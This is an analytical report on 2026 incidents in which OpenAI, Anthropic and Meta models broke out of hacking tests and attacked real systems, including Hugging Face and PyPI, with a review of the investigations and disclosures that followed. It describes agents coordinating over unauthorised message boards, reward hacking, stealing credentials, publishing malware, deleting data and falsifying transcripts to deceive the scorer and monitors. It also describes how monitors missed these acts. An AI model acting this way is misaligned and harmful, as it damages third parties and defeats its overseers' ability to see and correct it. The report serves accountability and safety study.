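The alert OpenAI received on July 19 concerned its own systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the exchange over the credentials his favourite detail of the story.

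OpenAI would probably have discovered the breach even if Hugging Face had missed it, because OpenAI had the stolen credentials. But it would have had to work out on its own where they came from, and the six-day gap between the end of the attack and the alert might have been much longer. The alert was partly luck, because it came from later activity that, according to OpenAI, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might not have investigated.

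It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have told the public about a breach that the victim had not announced. Staying silent would have been risky because, by July 20, Hugging Face had published its account, police had a report, and Hugging Face's records contained the name of OpenAI's server.

### What the later accounts added and corrected

In its post of July 21, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It explained that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that the models had escaped through an unknown flaw. It gave no dates for the attack and did not mention the events of May, June or early July. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had also caught the attack on Hugging Face.

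Three days later, Fortune reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). An unnamed source had meanwhile told Bloomberg that three models were involved, including one that OpenAI had trained without some of its usual techniques, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. OpenAI reported in August that two models were involved in the attack on Hugging Face and a third in the separate attack on OpenAI itself, which may explain the difference.

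On July 28, OpenAI described the "pre-release" model as an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. It named Artifactory for the first time and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. On July 29 it added that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its findings and that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would publish their own report on the agents' behaviour. Around the same time, Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents. Forlini contrasted this reconstruction with the seven bullet points in OpenAI's update.

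OpenAI's Black Hat talk on August 5 revealed that the events had begun two months earlier than was publicly known. Staff explained how the message board had started, how agents had reached the internet in May, and why the server had failed in July. Willison's timeline of the talk does not include the internal team's observation in late May or the alert of June 27. Both appeared in the technical report three weeks after the talk, along with the decision to let the run continue.

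The August accounts also corrected the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had believed that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But most of the agents had already found a way to get the answers by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, explains that the agents expected the scoring program to reject those answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. The break-in could not have improved the agents' results, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

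OpenAI gave four causes for the agents' behaviour. The first was reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by a method its developer did not intend. The others were that agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through unauthorised channels, and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the prototype for probing its surroundings when its normal tools did not work.

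OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It did warn the world, but the company had already received several smaller warnings. On August 26, OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post published with the report it wrote "should have".

More information about the events of May 13 emerged in September. OpenAI had reported that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that agents had taken over two user accounts the same day and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought this resembled a search for weaknesses, though they saw no sign that it had succeeded (The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*).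 OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. Its report did cover the event, but it did not describe the suspected probing.

### How long the disclosure took

OpenAI looks very prompt or very slow depending on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Days until the July 21 post | Days until the August 26 report |
|---|---|---|
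| First agent message, May 12 | 70 | 106 |
| Internal team's observation, about May 26 | 56 | 92 |
| First known security alert, June 27 | 24 | 60 |
| Link to Hugging Face, July 20 | 1 | 37 |

Counting from July 20 is the fairest way to judge how openly OpenAI handled the breach itself. OpenAI published a day after it had evidence that its models were responsible, before it understood much of what had happened. The full explanation took another five weeks, which is not obviously too long for an investigation involving hundreds of agents.

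The 24 days between the June 27 alert and the July announcement are a poor measure of how long OpenAI kept the breach secret, because the agents had not yet entered Hugging Face on June 27 and there was no such breach to disclose. OpenAI's mistake that day was letting the test continue. If it had stopped the test and investigated properly, there might have been nothing to announce in July.

Counting the delay from the first sign mainly measures how well OpenAI was watching, since nobody is known to have read the agent's note on May 12. It can also make the delay look longer when a company investigates thoroughly. OpenAI later found that an agent had written a file to the server on April 20, and counting from that date would add 22 days to the delay.

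The late May observation is the most awkward for OpenAI, because people at the company knew then that agents had reached the internet against its rules. If loss of control is enough to make an incident serious, this was already a serious incident, separate from the later breach. OpenAI first described it publicly at Black Hat, 71 days later, and said three weeks after that that staff had noticed it at the time. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company "knew" in late May. One team did know, but the leaders handling the July incident apparently did not. A company can hardly disclose what its staff have not passed on to its leaders, but if only the leaders' knowledge counted, poor internal communication would make any company look more honest.

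An earlier warning would have been useful to Hugging Face. On May 26, agents also used credentials they had found online to create a repository and set up a relay on its site. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity led to the July breach, and the team that noticed the internet access may not have known about it.

### How far to credit OpenAI's candour

OpenAI said within a day that it was the source of the attack, and it worked with the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for the collaboration in the July 21 post. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been transparent with law enforcement and other authorities. California's reporting law, where it applies, requires a report to the state but not a public account, so much of what OpenAI published was voluntary.

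Many of the facts that look worst for OpenAI come from OpenAI. For example, it disclosed that on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue on June 27, which no outsider could have discovered from Hugging Face's records. A company concerned only with its reputation could have left this out, at least for a while. But OpenAI may have expected the facts to come out anyway. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier in the week of the report, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

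The report also had gaps. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI did quote the models in its accompanying post, so the missing explanation from employees is the more important gap. Readers still do not know why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue, or what became of the observation in late May.

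Other incidents test OpenAI's candour better, because no victim had already made a public announcement that pointed to the company. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters had published the story, although some employees had known for weeks. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, employees reportedly learned that their agents were responsible only after an outside group found out. OpenAI had therefore failed to notice its agents' role, and the case is not evidence of concealment.

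California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that the company "thwarted" its inquiry by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims, and many of the 80 cases may have been minor. OpenAI's spokesperson called its response "extensive and transparent" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach a complete error but denied that OpenAI had hidden information (Infobae, *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado*, 2026).

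OpenAI deserves considerable credit for how it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the case is weak evidence of what it does when nobody else has gone public. OpenAI's account of the warning signs is also hard to check, because METR and Redwood's investigation covered only July 7 to July 13. It left out the late-May observation, the June alert and the July 5 incident.

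## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

On July 29, eight days after announcing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms they had accepted. They published it on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

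### The terms

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free credit for OpenAI's models, which they used to analyse the evidence.

The agreement covered seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

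OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. The investigators had no mandate to check the first claim. The period excluded the events of May and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. It included the June 27 alert and the July 5 security incident, but none of the seven questions concerned what OpenAI's staff had known or why they had let the tests continue. In practice, nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later.

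OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR had earlier worked under terms that were, at least on paper, tighter. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its whole published statement for OpenAI's approval.

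### How the picture changed with each visit

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, which ran from the evening of July 29 to July 31. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the main message board. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions because they were unsure how OpenAI had chosen the material and what was missing.

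On August 3 the investigators asked for a much wider set of transcripts, but offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this faster option and invited them back for August 5 and 6, when they measured how much was missing. In a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could at first find the writers of only three of those 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then collected a fuller set and invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16.

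By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. They repeated the sampling test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that created them. They estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

The extra material changed the investigators' conclusions. After the second visit, they still could not tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. On the third, they could see who had written and read each message, and they could make out large joint projects. They had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a word used all over the board, was a stage in some project, but it was part of the name of one of the main organising agents. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of the transcripts.

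A two-day investigation would probably have missed most of this. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, especially as its own check had confirmed how incomplete its first selection was. But the investigators had no right to return, and if OpenAI had refused, they could have published only a much weaker report.

### What the agents did

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test and intended each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them took part in unauthorised communication on the main board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The count of 700 is less certain than the count of 1,200 because it depends on an AI model's judgement of which agents had contributed to the attack.

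The attack spread quickly through the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. One agent, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own results, because the information would help the rest of the group.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one. An easy way for agents to report problems might have helped a little,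 though most never thought of telling anyone.

The investigators also found that many of the agents stopped running simultaneously, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. All eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until July 20, so it cannot have stopped them in response to the breach. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13, and the damage might have been worse if the others had not stopped earlier, apparently by luck.

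OpenAI's report contained more about the technical intrusion, the events before and after it, and the effects of training. The outside investigators added details about the scale of the agents' cooperation and examined the agents' reasons more closely. OpenAI had not published the agents' instructions, a gap that Forlini had pointed out and the investigators partly filled. They reported that the instructions clearly told each agent to use one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. The agents therefore knew they were breaking the rules of the test. The investigators also put more weight than OpenAI's technical report did on the agents' wish to fool the scoring program.

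### Records that the agents had altered

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. They believed that the scoring program would read the transcripts, and they wanted their cheating to look like honest work. All the false entries that the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot. Many agents also tried to change older records, but the investigators saw none succeed, though they warned that they could have missed more skilful alterations. They knew that their search had overlooked several cases, and they thought this was mostly because the falsification was often complex and hard to trace.

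OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless those logs differ from the transcripts it gave the investigators. OpenAI had received a draft with the investigators' finding a week before the two reports came out.

The copy of the message board may also be slightly unreliable. OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents gained access that could have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed much, but could not rule it out.

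An investigator who relies on an agent's log can therefore be misled even if nobody has erased anything. Investigators can address this by comparing the log with other records. In this case, the agents made almost no effort to disguise their written reasoning, and often stated in it exactly what they were trying to fake. Hugging Face also had its own record of what reached its servers. Investigators of an incident with no outside victim would not have this second set of records, and future agents may be less open in their reasoning.

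### Why AI models read most of the evidence

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the three investigators could have read only a tiny part of them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour and wrote summaries. Between the first and third visits, OpenAI raised the limit on how fast the investigators could use the model by a factor of ten.

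These AI assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records.

The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second assistant to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the plan.

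The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help judge the evidence, although it had taken part in the attack and was one of the models they were investigating. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would have been a useful check.

These errors do not undermine the evidence that the message board and the falsified records existed, because the investigators read many messages and selected passages themselves. Their finding that agents only rarely tried to deceive humans is more doubtful, because it depends on the assistants noticing deception and describing it accurately, which they had sometimes failed to do.

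### The dispute over independence

OpenAI called the investigation independent. Critics thought this was far too generous, because OpenAI had chosen the period it covered, limited the questions, controlled access to the evidence and kept the right to redact the report. OpenAI could also choose not to invite the same investigators next time. Some argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, although several of them praised the investigators for doing good work under the circumstances.

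Wijk and colleagues tried to address the worry about redaction with a statement on the first page that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They had arranged this statement as a safeguard, so that they could tell readers if OpenAI removed something important and would not agree on how to describe it. The redactions they marked include details of how OpenAI trained and used the prototype. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private version.

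The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident. They wrote that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stood by their claims and conclusions. Their concern is reasonable, because the public may learn less if companies stop inviting investigators. Still, readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter without it.

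The redaction statement is a good response to the fear that OpenAI removed facts that would have overturned the findings. The investigators also published a finding about altered records that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, which is some evidence that they were not simply protecting the company. But the statement does not address the criticism about scope. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how its staff had handled the earlier warning signs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims, so the public still had only OpenAI's own account of these matters.

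### METR's proposal for deeper investigations

METR described a more ambitious kind of investigation the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

Investigators would first establish what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour. In that case, fixing the test environment would leave the problem in the model. Finally, they would judge whether the developer's planned remedies were likely to work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggested that a narrower one could establish the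 basic facts sooner.

The table compares the access METR asked for with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

| Access in METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the prototype |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for July 7–13 |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
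| Remove parts of the training data and test the effect | Outside the agreed questions |

The investigators were seriously limited because they could not run the prototype. They could read what it had done, but could not test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation, or whether it would refuse to do something worse. OpenAI had withdrawn the prototype from use after the breach and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, and OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage that a later investigation could still use under strict controls. For now, the only explanation of how training contributed to the breach comes from OpenAI.

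Air-accident investigators have much stronger powers. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, has a legal duty to investigate civil aviation accidents. It decides what to examine, can subpoena records and witnesses, and publishes its own finding on the probable cause. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts, because few other people know the aircraft as well, but they do not control the report. The board's investigations often take a year or more, whereas Wijk and colleagues published four weeks after their first visit began. A similar agency for AI would probably need to publish early findings, since developers may replace the model before a full report is ready. The agency would not need an invitation from the developer, which METR needed at OpenAI and needs for its planned review at Anthropic.

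## Anthropic and Meta: incidents found by searching old records

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old test records to find out whether its Claude models had ever done something similar, although nobody had accused it of anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

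Anthropic found suspicious records on the first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By July 24 it had identified all three incidents. On July 27 it notified Irregular, the security company that had built the tests, and tried to notify the three organisations, but could reach only two. Neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic published its account on July 30, while it was still trying to contact the third.

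The disclosure delay was therefore three days for the victims Anthropic could reach and six days for the public. But the earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew about any of them.

### What the models did

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the classifiers that protect released products, though they had received their usual safety training.

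Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, did the most damage. It attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name. Over four runs it took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it recognised that the company was real, but this never made it stop. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

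Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python packages. The software ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic defences removed it about an hour later. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

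The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it saw that the system had nothing to do with the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its newest model had behaved best. Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same record, and the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

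### A fourth incident

In August, while collecting records to give to METR, Anthropic found a set of hacking tests that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This was the earliest known incident, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) made it public on September 9.

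Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is fairly reassuring, although the search relied on Claude to recognise Claude's misconduct. In a separate test, Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The large search did find that incident again, so it did not make the same mistake, at least in that case.

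### How often this happens

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. If each run has the same chance *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others, the chance of no incident in *N* runs is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, which is wide because the estimate of *p* comes from only three incidents.

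| Test runs | Chance of at least one incident | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.4–6% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 4–46% |
| 100,000 | 88% | 36–99.8% |

A developer that ran a test a few hundred times would probably see nothing wrong, but an incident would be likely over a whole testing programme. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so someone could have predicted from these figures that an incident would eventually happen, but not in which run.

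The calculation depends on the runs being independent, and they were not. All the incidents came from tests that one company had left connected to the internet. A model in a properly sealed test would have to break out before it could harm anyone, but the danger in an open test could be very high. When Anthropic simulated a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The figure of 1 in 47,000 is probably an average of many nearly safe runs and a few very dangerous ones. Repeating an open test could therefore cause several incidents in a week, while running a sealed one another 10,000 times would add little risk.

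Four of the six runs hit the same company in the same exercise, so the runs were also clustered. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to about 1 in 23,500. In the same simulation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, so a rate based on older models may be too high for newer ones.

It is unclear what the 141,006 runs were. BTW Media warns against using the figure to calculate a general failure rate, because the runs differed in model, test, set-up and date. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the U.S. Congress, asked Anthropic which period, models and types of test the runs covered, and complained that it had not fully answered. The January incident came from records outside the 141,006, so adding it to the other three would not give a better rate. Dividing four incidents by 481 million records gives about 1 in 120 million, which is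 even less useful because many of those records had nothing to do with hacking.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations". That rate is compatible with Anthropic's numbers, but Irregular did not publish the counts behind it. Checking whether the connection is open would do far more to prevent the next incident than refining any of these rates.

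### Meta and the other developers

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI and Meta. On August 4, OpenAI disclosed that during one of Irregular's tests, a model had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. This incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach.

The next day, The Information reported an incident involving a Meta model, and Meta then confirmed it, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. Meta had learned of this from Irregular, and there is no sign that it had searched its own records first. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

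Griffin and Metz identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had recently released. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, pointed out that Meta had not named the model or the victim in its statement. Meta also did not explain what the model had taken or whether it had recognised that the target was real. Anthropic had answered these questions for each of its July incidents, so outsiders could compare Anthropic's three models with each other but not with Meta's.

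Irregular published its own account later in August, after deliberately waiting for its customers to give theirs. This was considerate to the customers, but it meant that the public heard about the problem one developer at a time. Irregular argued that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents, because they came from the same underlying problem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, at least from the victims' point of view. Irregular never gave a total, although it was the only company that could have counted the incidents across several developers.

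Anthropic had urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. A comparison by ComplexDiscovery (2026), first published on August 10, covered incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose test had allowed its model to reach too many outside sites. It included none at Google, which may have searched and found nothing, found something and not disclosed it, or never searched. A review that found nothing would still be worth publishing, because estimating how common these incidents are requires knowing how many runs passed without one.

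### Was it only an operational failure?

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By this it meant that the fault lay mainly in how people had set up the tests. The models had false information about where they were, and instructions to attack something as part of an exercise. They didn't need to break out, because the connection was already open.

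Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also blamed the set-up, telling Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". A faulty set-up would explain why models from three competing developers all had incidents in tests by the same company.

In September, Anthropic largely withdrew its July account of what the models believed, admitting that it had made strong claims based only on what they had written in their reasoning. Its researchers had since shown other copies of Mythos 5 the individual computer outputs from the PyPI incident, without the surrounding record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the output as real for only about 1% of its actions.

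The researchers also re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of these re-runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It abandoned the real PyPI only when the evidence stated outright that it was on the public internet.

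Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they had done. The experiments are limited because the re-runs started partway through an attack, and a model may simply continue what it has begun. But Anthropic's correction is more credible because the company had little to gain by replacing a flattering explanation with a worse one.

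An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also counts against the purely operational reading. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so an accidentally open connection cannot explain the series of unauthorised actions the model took online.

The break-ins happened because the connection was open and the models showed poor judgement. Either a properly sealed test or more careful models would have prevented them. Irregular could fix the test set-up, and nobody else needed to worry if that was the whole problem. But Anthropic's outside partners needed to know if Mythos 5 was reckless, because some of them had access to it without its hacking safeguards.

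### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused its own and outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, then restarted them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes the rules. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each test. Testers should also check that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. Instructions should forbid the model to use the internet, not just state that it has no access. A monitor should stop any run that goes beyond its limits and alert a person.

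Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's source.

Newer models also seem to behave better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the version with stricter safeguards, suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. This caveat is serious because Mythos 5 did its harm while insisting that it was in a simulation.

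Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The terms look much better than those of the outside investigation at OpenAI. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. It can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

METR has since published two other pieces about Anthropic, but neither gives the results of this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report, using only the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. The other piece is about how AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate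 from the work on the break-ins. For now, nearly everything known about the incidents comes from Anthropic. The main exception is the record of the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic has published so that other researchers can check its analysis.

### Would anyone have found out?

Several parties could have noticed the incidents before July 23. Anthropic and Irregular had the records, and at least two of the victims missed the intrusions. PyPI's defences removed the malicious package, but apparently nobody traced it to an AI company. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to step in.

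Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account mostly supports him, though the company might eventually have found them as it extended its monitoring. In August it conceded that its months of work to strengthen monitoring of AI agents had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. For most tests, it had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

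Irregular argued that such incidents are hard to spot because the records of a hacking test are full of attacks, most of them legitimate, and the models usually strayed only after hundreds of steps. This is a fair explanation of why an ordinary security alarm would not have helped. But Anthropic's three incidents stayed hidden for months mainly because nobody had checked something narrower, whether Claude had reached the internet. Once Anthropic checked, it found them in about a day.

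OpenAI's announcement, which followed Hugging Face's, prompted Anthropic to ask. Irregular then reviewed its own records and alerted Meta. Even the January incident was found only because Anthropic was preparing records for an outside investigator. If OpenAI had not made its announcement in July, at least two of Anthropic's victims might still not know that anyone had broken in.

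## The German wiki: an incident made public by researchers and reporters

In May and June 2026, another group of OpenAI's agents used a little-known German website as a message board to help each other cheat on their tasks. OpenAI did not mention this in its August report on the Hugging Face breach. The public learned of it on September 4, when four researchers published thousands of the agents' messages and Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

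### How the researchers found the messages

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, were searching the internet for agents acting without permission. They searched partly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for message boards if it went rogue, according to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

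They found DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site was 25 years old and almost abandoned, with about 20 edits in the decade before AI agents made more than 15,000. Von Arx and Slade Byrd, with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, described the find in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026). They posted it at collusion.wiki with the messages so that others could check their work.

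The agents had the harmless task of looking up public statistics, such as American tobacco use in 1990, sometimes within about a minute. They had permission to read web pages but not to write to them, and they found a way to write to them anyway. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so they could cheat by sharing answers.

The agents first posted on DseWiki on May 24 and made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. The site's administrator tried to delete the pages but could not keep up, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. The agents stopped abruptly on June 22 and returned only on July 1 and 2.

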